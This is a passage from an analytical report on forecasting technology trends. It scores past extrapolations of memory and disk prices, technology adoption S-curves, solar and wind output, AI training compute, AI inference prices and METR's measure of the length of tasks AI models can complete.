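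Other prices have surged too. TechSpot cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that memory prices rose by more than 400% from the start of 2024 to the summer of 2026. Notebookcheck reports that manufacturers' contract price for an older type of one-gigabyte chip reached $25 in August 2026, 8.6 times its June 2016 price. That figure probably overstates the rise for memory as a whole, because makers have moved capacity away from older chips. The price of Kretzschmar's 20-terabyte drive rose from $249.99 to $549.99 in two years.

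The main cause is demand from AI data centres. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. In *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, Shanklin (2026) attributes the doubling of disk prices to the same demand.

Most of the 2026 forecast error came from a decade of slower progress rather than from the shortage. The DRAM forecast was already 55 times too low in September 2025, before most of the surge, and the disk forecast was nearly 150 times too low in November 2024. On a log scale, about 70% of the 2026 error in each forecast had built up by those dates.

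Nobody yet knows how much of the surge will last. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects price rises to shrink to between 0% and 5% a quarter by late 2027, which would still not bring prices down. A random-walk forecast treats the whole surge as permanent, so if memory returns to its 2025 price, a forecast made in March 2026 will have started more than four times too high.

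### Computing over the very long run

Rates of progress can also rise for decades. Farmer and Lafond cite two long-run studies of computers, Nordhaus (2007) and Nagy et al. (2011), which found faster-than-exponential improvement, meaning that the percentage rate itself increases. If the cost of a calculation falls by 20% a year for 20 years and then by 40% a year, a forecast that extends the first rate will be about 18 times too high after ten years at the faster rate.

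Farmer and Lafond infer that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less. Their longest computing series covers 38 years, so their tests could hardly have detected a gradual acceleration in computing. The long-run evidence is also compatible with the recent slowdown in memory and disks, because a computer's performance depends on much more than the price of storage. But price forecasts made in 2013 for DRAM and disks were far too low, and a forecaster who had expected even faster progress because of the long-run acceleration would have made them lower still.

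## Adoption curves of 120 technologies

A technology's cost can keep falling for decades, but its adoption has to level off. Once nearly every household owns a refrigerator, most new ones replace old ones. A forecast that extends exponential growth in adoption will eventually be too high, so the forecaster needs to know when the growth will slow.

Researchers usually describe adoption with an S-curve. The simplest is the logistic curve:

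adoption = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If log adoption rises by 0.30 a year at first, it rises by 0.27 a year when adoption is at a tenth of the ceiling and by 0.15 a year when it is at half.

Early data contain almost no information about L. The table shows two hypothetical products that both start with 1,000 users and have the same growth rate, k = 0.3, but different ceilings.

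| Year | Users if the ceiling is 1 million | Users if the ceiling is 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4,460 | 4,480 |
| 10 | 19,700 | 20,000 |
| 15 | 82,600 | 89,200 |
| 20 | 287,000 | 388,000 |
| 30 | 890,000 | 4.5 million |
| 50 | 1 million | 10 million |

The two products differ by less than 2% after ten years, a gap that ordinary errors in sales figures would hide, but they differ tenfold after 50 years.

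### Why fitted ceilings are too low

Wagenvoort (2026), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that estimates of the ceiling are usually too low. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 noisy logistic curves with a known ceiling, then fitted S-curves to 50 yearly observations from each.

When the data ended at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was 40% of the true ceiling, even though the fitting method assumed the right kind of noise. The more common method, nonlinear least squares, gave a median estimate of 70% of the true ceiling, but its estimates were far more scattered, with the middle half ranging from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. The downward bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve.

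The estimated growth rates were nearly right, because early data show the growth rate clearly. But a curve with a lower ceiling and an earlier midpoint fits the same data almost as well as the true curve. Forecasts made when adoption was at 5% of its ceiling followed the true curve up to about 20% and then levelled off too soon. Wagenvoort suggests that this helps explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

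The point at which the bias disappears depends on the set-up. The bias disappeared at about 25% of the ceiling when Wagenvoort kept all the earlier observations as new ones arrived, and at about 20% for another S-curve, the Gompertz. The basic difficulty affects any series that might level off, including the AI task lengths that some forecasters fit with S-curves.

### Filtering 1,362 series

Forecasters can improve on these fits by using information from technologies whose adoption has already levelled off. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues did this with 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026). Wagenvoort's thesis, which includes an earlier version of the study, explains how they chose the technologies.

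| Filter | Series left |
|---|---|
| All series collected | 1,362 |
| At least 10 data points | 958 |
| Adoption above 80% of the estimated ceiling | 668 |
| At least five points below 35% of the ceiling | 457 |
| One series for each technology | 155 |
| No unclear ceiling, erratic data or non-technology | 121 |
| No near-duplicate | 120 |

The adoption data are much more varied than the cost data, where chemicals dominate. They cover kidney transplants, flush toilets, hybrid corn, Japanese beer production and the monasteries of twelfth-century Europe. About a third of the series measure a share, such as the percentage of children vaccinated, and the rest measure an amount, such as kilometres of canal.

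Like Farmer and Lafond's filter for improving technologies, these filters depend on how each series ended. The 80% rule alone removed 290 series. The researchers also removed carbon capture, high-speed rail and satellite launches because their growth showed no sign of a ceiling. A forecaster would most want to know how well the method works in cases like these.

Some of the data cleaning also removed shocks. The researchers deleted a wartime jump from the data on American bauxite production and the years around a financial crisis from the data on South Korea's gold reserves. They dropped Japan's pre-war sugar consumption and treated the recovery after the war as the start of adoption. These choices may make sense for studying the shape of normal growth, but wars and financial crises can make real forecasts wrong.

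The researchers also put back the series they had removed in the last two steps, tested all 154 technologies, and got similar results. The restored series had already passed the earlier filters, so this test doesn't cover technologies that never approached a ceiling. Wagenvoort acknowledges that the data over-represent successful technologies and that forecasts for others could be less accurate.

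Selection also complicates the study's finding that newer technologies spread faster. A technology introduced in 1990 could be included only if its adoption had nearly levelled off by the time the researchers collected the data, so the collection leaves out recent technologies that spread slowly.

### An asymmetric curve

The logistic curve is symmetric, so adoption slows down after the midpoint as gradually as it sped up before it. The researchers preferred the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which has an extra constant, β, that controls how early growth slows:

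growth rate = k·[1 − (Y/L)^β]

Here Y is current adoption. With β = 1 this is the logistic curve. The researchers chose β = 2/3 for all 120 technologies, which makes growth slow down sooner.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate left, β = 1 | Growth rate left, β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 90% | 10% | 7% |

With β = 2/3, yearly additions peak when adoption reaches 46% of its ceiling. The peak comes at 50% for the logistic curve and at 37% for the Gompertz curve, whose growth rate falls from the start.

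After the researchers rescaled each technology to the same ceiling, speed and starting date, the curve with β = 2/3 explained 93% of the variation in the data. This is a strong regularity, but the fit relies on hindsight, because a forecaster doesn't know a technology's ceiling, speed or starting date.

The exact value of β matters less, since forecasts were similar for values between about 0.5 and 1. Estimating β separately for each technology made the forecast ranges less reliable. These results may help explain why other studies disagree about the shape of the curve. Tankwa, Vazquez Bassat and colleagues (2025) examined 27 datasets on national adoption and found that the logistic curve described them simply and robustly. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that adoption is not logistic when the data include how intensively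 people use a technology as well as how many have it.

### Forecasts from an early stage

The forecasting method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior for the ceiling, growth rate, timing and noise, describing which values seem plausible before the forecaster looks at the technology's data. It then gives more weight to values that fit the data. The prior for the ceiling is very wide and peaks at 36 times current adoption.

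A computer draws a million combinations of these four quantities, favouring those that fit both the prior and the data. It keeps every hundredth combination and simulates one future path from each. The median of the 10,000 paths is the forecast, and their spread gives the range. When the data cover only the first few percent of the curve, the prior largely determines the ceiling.

The researchers hindcast each technology from several stages of adoption. They had enough early data to start at 5% of the adoption ceiling for 68 technologies and at 50% for all 120. They measured the forecast horizon as a share of the ceiling rather than in years, because one technology may take ten years to spread and another a century.

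Wagenvoort and colleagues report that the forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when they look decades ahead and the technology has reached only 5% of its ceiling. Wagenvoort's thesis reports somewhat larger errors, with median absolute log errors of up to 1.02. Its worked example converts a log error of 0.25 into 28%, which implies natural logarithms. The table shows the corresponding error factors for forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling.

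| Adoption at the target date | β = 2/3 | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ceiling | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The thesis describes such errors as typically within a factor of two, but that is true only of the first row. The working paper, which is the later version, may have smaller errors. It is safer to assume that forecasts are typically off by a factor of two to three. Forecasts with errors of that size are still useful, because adoption grows tenfold between 5% and 50% of the ceiling.

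The curve with β = 2/3 did slightly better than the logistic at every target. The Gompertz did better at short range but was strongly biased towards low forecasts. The researchers also tried the Bass model, which separates people who adopt independently from people who copy earlier adopters. It did substantially worse and also gave forecasts that were too low, but they had not adapted the priors to it and drew no strong conclusion.

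Forecasts of the final level were more accurate when made at 5% of the ceiling than at 10% or 25%, despite using less data, probably because of the prior. At 5%, the true ceiling is 20 times current adoption, not far from the prior's peak of 36 times. At 25%, the true ceiling is four times current adoption, but the prior still gives more weight to much higher values. Priors suited to each stage reduced the errors, so a forecaster who can recognise the stage from the shape of the data should do better.

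### Widening the ranges

The original forecast ranges were too narrow, mainly because adoption exceeded the high forecasts too often. For forecasts made when adoption had reached 5% of its ceiling, the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by up to 30 percentage points. At 50%, the largest gap was 17 points.

The ranges needed widening partly because the method underestimated growth. When adoption had reached 5% of its ceiling, the typical estimate of the growth rate was about three-quarters of the value from the full record. The researchers also think their model describes the noise wrongly at the beginning and end of adoption. When they applied the method to artificial data that followed the model exactly, the ranges needed almost no widening.

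They therefore stretched the ranges, the upper half more than the lower, and left the median unchanged. For a forecast made at 5% of the ceiling, a value at three times the median moves to 8.3 times, and one at a third of the median moves to a little over a fifth. This reduced the largest gaps to between 10 and 14 points, roughly what chance could produce with this many technologies.

Like Farmer and Lafond's θ, the widening is estimated from the same errors it corrects. To test it, the researchers left out one technology at a time, recalculated the widening from the rest and applied it to the one left out. The results barely changed, which is good evidence that no single technology determined the widening.

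But that test did not cover the whole method, because the researchers had also used the complete records to choose β and the strength of the link between one year's shock and the next, and to develop the priors. They reasonably expect little overfitting, since the same values apply to all 120 technologies, but the published accuracy may still be slightly better than a forecaster would achieve with a new technology.

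### Ceilings that move

The method assumes a fixed ceiling, and that assumption failed badly for natural gas and hydropower. In 30-year hindcasts, actual use of both ended up above even the widened ranges. Their shares of the world's energy had changed little, but total energy use grew by about 2% a year, enough to raise a ceiling by about 80% over 30 years.

The researchers got good results for both fuels by letting the ceiling rise by 2% a year. But this is not a general solution, because oil use grew more slowly than that after the early 1980s and nuclear output has fallen slightly in recent decades.

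Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against confusing market share, total stock and the amount added each year, because one can level off while another keeps growing. The choice of scale also matters. If adoption goes from 10% to 20% to 30%, it rises by 10 percentage points each time, but its growth rate falls from 100% to 50%.

Tankwa treats S-curves as a common pattern, not as an explanation of growth or a law that every technology must follow. Wagenvoort and colleagues call the shapes "remarkably universal" but do not claim to know what causes them. The difference between a pattern and an explanation matters most to a forecaster when the causes of growth change.

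With data up to 1974, for example, the method forecast about 11,000 terawatt-hours of nuclear energy in 2024, more than four times the actual 2,500. The early data could not have revealed the accidents and regulations that followed. The actual figure was still inside the 95% range, near the bottom. A hindcast using data up to 1984, after growth had visibly slowed, was much closer.

### Solar and wind

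Wagenvoort and colleagues applied the method to solar and wind power, which were not among the 120 technologies. The forecasts below are for energy supplied in 2050, in petawatt-hours (trillions of kilowatt-hours). The 2024 figures, the wind median and the estimated stages of adoption come from Wagenvoort's thesis.

| | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supplied in 2024 | 1.9 | Just over 2 |
| Median forecast for 2050 | About 85 | About 5 |
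| 90% range for 2050 | 18 to 290 | 4 to 17 |
| Estimated share of ceiling reached | 2.2% (0.3% to 14%) | 43% (12% to 63%) |

The range for solar is wide because its growth is still hard to distinguish from a noisy exponential. Its ceiling could be seven times the current level or 300 times. Wind's growth seems to have begun slowing, so its ceiling is easier to estimate from the data.

Even at the bottom of the solar range, output would grow about ninefold by 2050, to more than twice the 7.7 petawatt-hours in a typical scenario from the United Nations climate panel's latest assessment. The researchers conclude that even the panel's most ambitious scenarios are too low for solar.

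The top of the range, 290 petawatt-hours, is harder to believe. The median forecast is about equal to all the useful energy the world consumes today. If consumption keeps growing by 2% a year, it will be about 1.7 times as large in 2050, and the top of the range would be roughly twice that. The method uses only solar's past output and the priors, so it doesn't account for energy demand or solar's falling costs. The thesis version gave an even wider range, 13 to 470 petawatt-hours.

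Solar and wind do not follow a neat S-curve within countries, according to *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026), a study from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. Growth is erratic at first, then takes off and accelerates briefly until the technology supplies about 3% of the country's electricity. Growth then stays roughly steady for a long period, with bursts and slowdowns, but is slower overall than at its first peak.

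Linear growth soon falls far behind exponential growth. For example, a hypothetical technology that supplies 3% of electricity and gains 0.5 percentage points a year would reach 8% after ten years. If its share grew by 20% a year instead, it would reach almost 19%.

In hindcasts, measures based on these phases forecast better than either year-on-year trends or fitted S-curves. This result agrees with Wagenvoort's finding that an S-curve fitted to one short record is unreliable, but it is weaker evidence against a method that also uses the experience of 120 other technologies. The two patterns can also coexist for a while, because world output can accelerate as more countries take off, even if each country grows steadily. But that acceleration becomes harder to sustain once most large countries have passed the early phase.

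Forecasts of renewable capacity in 2030 depend heavily on the method used. At the COP28 climate conference in 2023, governments pledged to triple the world's renewable capacity by 2030. Jakhmola and colleagues built a probabilistic model from the experience of early-adopting countries, and meeting the pledge fell near the 95th percentile of their projections. Wagenvoort instead fitted a logistic curve to solar capacity and corrected the estimated ceiling for its downward bias. In this forecast, solar capacity grows almost fivefold between 2024 and 2030, enough to slightly exceed the pledge even if other renewables don't grow.

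Wagenvoort presents this projection to illustrate the correction, which worked well in simulations with little noise. The solar data were about five times as noisy as those simulations, and the correction is less reliable at that noise level.

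## AI training compute and the price of running models

Records of the computation used to train AI models and the price of running them resemble the cost and production records of older technologies, but they are much shorter.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and includes both the main training run and later fine-tuning.

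OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) shows two ways of estimating the compute used to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The first counts operations. Classifying one image takes 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each of which is two operations, and learning from the image takes about three times as much work. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so the total is nearly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations (FLOP). The second method multiplies the number of chips, the training time and the chips' top speed, then assumes that the chips achieved a third of that speed, and it gives almost the same answer. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

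### Extending OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI made such estimates for well-known models that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers published enough detail. On the fitted line, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program from October 2017 that plays the board game Go.

OpenAI did not publish a dated forecast. It warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. But it saw reasons for the growth to continue for several more years, and thought it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

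The table extends the line from AlphaGo Zero's 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The later figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are OpenAI's language models, and the Grok models are from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Model and release date | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Compute on OpenAI's line (FLOP) | Times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
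| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 300 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4,000 |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10³⁰ | 20,000 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10³¹ | 50,000 |

OpenAI also described its trend as roughly tenfold a year. With that rounder figure, the forecast for July 2025 is 16,000 times too high.

The trend failed almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a LessWrong post, found that the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings.

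Secret training runs cannot explain the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At the efficiency of that training run, the data centre could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. OpenAI's trend line for November 2026 is about 90,000 times higher.

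### Why the line failed

The growth rate, the starting point and a later slowdown all contributed to the error. Epoch AI collected many more models for a 2024 study, and we can use its results to estimate roughly how much each factor contributed. The table shows the July 2025 forecast with one part changed at a time.

| Forecast for July 2025 | FLOP | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rate, starting from AlphaGo Zero | 2.4 × 10³¹ | 48,000 too high |
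| 6.9-fold a year, starting from AlphaGo Zero | 4.5 × 10²⁹ | 900 too high |
| 6.9-fold a year, starting from a more typical level | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 42 too high |
| 4.2-fold a year, starting from that level | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 too low |

The 6.9-fold rate is Epoch's estimate for models released from 2010 to June 2020 that were among the ten largest at the time. Epoch used a broader set of models than OpenAI did, but its data also include two years after OpenAI's analysis. The typical level in late 2017, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, is calculated backwards from GPT-3, assuming growth of 4.2-fold a year, which is Epoch's estimate for the period after 2018.

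The three changes are similar in size on a log scale. The last row uses hindsight for both its rate and its starting point, so it explains the error but is weak evidence of what a forecaster could have achieved in 2018.

AlphaGo Zero was a poor starting point because it was unusual in using most of its compute to play simulated games that produced training data. Epoch found that AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, AlphaGo Master, by themselves distort the trend among the largest models, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

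Growth in training compute also slowed. Even without the two AlphaGo programs, a model with a slowdown fitted the data better than one with a constant growth rate in all 1,000 resampled versions of the dataset. Epoch dates the slowdown to between late 2016 and mid-2019. Epoch's tentative explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they needed large, specially built clusters of chips.

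The short window made these problems hard to see, but a longer one would not have solved them. OpenAI later added models going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled only about every two years before 2012. Extending that slower rate from AlphaGo Zero gives a forecast for July 2025 that is 230 times too low.

Forecasters could have seen from OpenAI's own cost figures that growth in training compute might soon slow. OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". Going from $5 million to $1 trillion is a 200,000-fold increase. At the compute trend's growth rate of 11.5-fold a year, that takes five years, or six if each dollar buys 50% more computing power every year. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) questioned the pace within two months of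 OpenAI's analysis. Even a brief look at what drove the trend would have improved a forecast that only extrapolated it.

### Scoring the slower trends

In 2022, Epoch's researchers estimated that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. They counted a model as notable if, for example, it was highly cited or set a record. In 2024, they recommended four- to fivefold a year as a baseline for future growth.

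As a check, Epoch extended both growth rates from GPT-3. Fourfold growth gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ by the release of Gemini Ultra, a Google model from December 2023. Epoch estimated that the two models used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. But the data behind the growth rates included both models, so this was not an out-of-sample test.

Epoch also calculated growth rates using only models released before GPT-3. Training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the largest ones. Extrapolating to Grok 4 gives an estimate that is four times too low with the first rate and 12 times too high with the second. A forecaster in 2020 with good data would still have had to choose between two rates whose forecasts for 2025 differed by a factor of about 50.

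Grok 3 and Grok 4 came out after the 2022 and 2024 estimates, so they are a fairer test of those estimates. The table projects the 2022 rate forward from GPT-3 and the 2024 rates forward from Gemini Ultra.

| Trend | Grok 3, February 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Largest known run, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 estimate, fourfold a year | 2.2 times too low | 1.4 times too low | 3.7 times too high |
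| 2024 estimate, fourfold a year | 1.7 times too low | 1.1 times too low | 4.7 times too high |
| 2024 estimate, fivefold a year | 1.3 times too low | 1.3 times too high | 8.8 times too high |

The 2025 forecasts were accurate. The compute of the largest training run grew more than a thousandfold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and extrapolating the 2022 rate missed the final figure by a factor of only 1.4. This gives some support to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that counts compute trends among the AI forecasting inputs with real predictive value. But the two Grok models came from one company within five months, so they count as little more than one test.

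The 2026 column looks much worse because a September 2026 summary by Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If nobody had trained a larger model, the size of the largest run had not grown for 14 months. But a company may have trained one without disclosing its size. A run of 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have matched the 2022 trend exactly, and the largest known data centre could complete it in less than a month.

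In November 2026, Epoch still estimated that the compute used to train leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. That rate comes from a trend line fitted to six years of data. A single year without growth would lower it only slightly, so it doesn't show that growth continued through 2026.

How long training compute can keep growing also depends on why it is growing. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the increase since 2010 to higher spending. *Trends in AI* reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year, which together give roughly fivefold annual growth in compute. Training compute therefore depends on company budgets much more directly than the price of aluminium or DRAM does. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch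 AI warns that this source of growth could run out around 2027.

### The largest models and the best ones

People usually forecast training compute to predict how capable AI will be, but the largest training run may be the wrong measure for that purpose. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A forecast that assumed fivefold annual growth would have predicted a 56-fold increase, more than 18 times too high for those models.

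The cause was a change in training methods. Developers had spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the later stages. From about September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made the later stages far more productive. Epoch estimates that developers using these techniques could match earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model and released GPT-5, which probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks.

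Epoch expected this to be temporary, because the later stages would soon become too large to keep growing so quickly. Evidence suggests it has lasted longer at Anthropic. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. That is less than a quarter of the estimate for Grok 3, a model from early 2025. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that McCandlish's figure includes the later stages of training. A reply in the same LessWrong thread adds that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since he said only "most".

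The definition of training compute has become less clear. Epoch counts the final training run and leaves out the experiments that precede it. It also asks whether the count for a small model should include the compute of a larger model that generated some of the small model's training data.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Many developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate training compute. Epoch therefore grades the estimates in its database by confidence. According to Our World in Data, the 90% range extends a factor of three in either direction for a "confident" estimate, a factor of ten for a "likely" one and a factor of 31 for a "speculative" one.

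Epoch estimates the undisclosed training compute of some models from their benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6. The method also tends to overestimate the compute used for newer models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same score with less. McCandlish said that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models too.

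Estimates of a model's training compute can differ severalfold. For GPT-4.5, one of Epoch's lists gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch expects that GPT-4.5's training cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million, but uses about $200 million in a worked example. At Grok 4's cost per operation, those amounts would buy between 2 × 10²⁶ and nearly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three to eight times the listed figure.

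Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is uncertain. Epoch started with what it knew about Grok 3 and added assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, relying on public statements that were "often vague". The 2022 trend's forecast for Grok 4 would have been about twice the true figure if that figure were three times lower than Epoch's estimate, and a quarter of it if it were three times higher. The data are therefore too uncertain to show whether fourfold or fivefold growth was the better forecast, but no plausible correction would make OpenAI's trend line accurate.

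Forecasts about thresholds are especially sensitive to these errors. Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. It estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but this estimate is speculative, and its range starts at 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Companies usually charge for AI models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Prices per token are hard to compare over time because the models keep improving. Researchers therefore choose a level of performance, such as a test score, and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it.

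Silicon Canals reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, eventually fell to $0.07. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model from a different company, matched the score at that price.

Epoch's 2025 estimates of how fast the price of running AI models falls range from ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. A job that costs $100 today would cost $1.23 after two years of ninefold falls, or about a hundredth of a cent after two years of 900-fold falls. An average of such different rates would be of little use in forecasting the price of a particular task.

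An invented example shows how the choice of level can change the rate. Three models come out over a year:

| Release date | Test score | Price of running the test |
|---|---|---|
| January | 72 | $100 |
| July | 69 | $5 |
| The next January | 71 | $8 |

The price of a score of at least 70 falls from $100 to $8 in a year, a 12.5-fold drop. The price of a score of at least 68 falls 20-fold in the first six months, a rate of 400-fold a year, and then stops falling. A single release can produce a very high annual rate when the rate is measured over a short period.

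Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated a narrower range in *The Price of Progress*. They assembled a large dataset of what it costs to run whole benchmarks, and found that the price of reaching a given score falls by an estimated five- to tenfold a year for frontier models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software tasks. The price of running a benchmark depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens to reach an answer, the answer costs twice as much.

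In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2025). His example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over that period of about 16 months, his rule would predict only about a 22-fold fall. The example also compares two different models, so it doesn't hold performance fixed.

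Altman's figure is at the fast end of Gundlach and colleagues' range. After three years, a task that initially cost $100 would cost $0.80 at the slow end of that range and $0.10 at the fast end.

Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the price of a given level of AI performance was dropping faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. This supports the earlier forecasts that prices would fall, but it doesn't show which rate was right, because even a fivefold annual fall is much faster than the long-run average of about 2.3-fold for DNA sequencing.

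### Why this is not an ordinary unit cost

Holding AI performance fixed is an attempt to keep the product the same over time, as Nagy and colleagues required for their cost series. But two models with the same test score may differ much more than two tonnes of aluminium do, for example in speed, reliability or skill at tasks outside the test.

The AI price record also consists of many short series, whereas the transistor record follows one product for 38 years. Each AI series starts when a state-of-the-art model first reaches a given level of performance, often at a premium price, and the price falls as smaller models reach the same level. The series ends when buyers lose interest in that level and researchers move to a higher one, so it covers the period when the price falls fastest.

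AI chips have a more conventional unit cost, the cost of a unit of computing power. *Trends in AI* estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so this cost has fallen by about 33% a year. That rate is between the historical rates for laser diodes and DRAM. Progress was uneven, with almost no gain until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

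Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in AI prices. If the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year and chips account for a factor of 1.5, the remaining factor of about three to seven must come from other sources, such as smaller models, better software or lower profit margins. These can change independently, and a price war can cut margins only once.

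A forecast of this price is also a poor guide to a customer's total bill. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models. A company that always buys the best model may therefore pay more each year, even while last year's performance gets much cheaper.

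## The length of tasks AI models can complete

Test scores stop at 100%, so they can't keep growing exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no upper limit. It rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR calls this the model's "time horizon". "Task length" is a clearer name, because the number describes the difficulty of the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

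### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person one to 30 seconds. The others take about a minute to about 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to use graphics chips to greatly speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

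The researchers first timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They usually took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's human time, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours. For 21 tasks, they estimated the time. They then ran 13 AI models, released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times on each task, and software scored the results.

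For each model, they fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−β·(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's task length, the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, h was 59 minutes. The model's chance of success was 80% on 15-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetric on a log scale, about 20% on tasks of nearly four hours.

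A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times used to measure task length are for people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real issues from METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model with a task length of eight hours therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

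### Two growth rates from the same data

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of task length against release date. They found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% range of 171 to 249), or 3.3-fold growth a year. When they used only models from 2024, the doubling time was 104 days, or about 11-fold growth a year. They had much less confidence in the recent trend, which they based on only six models.

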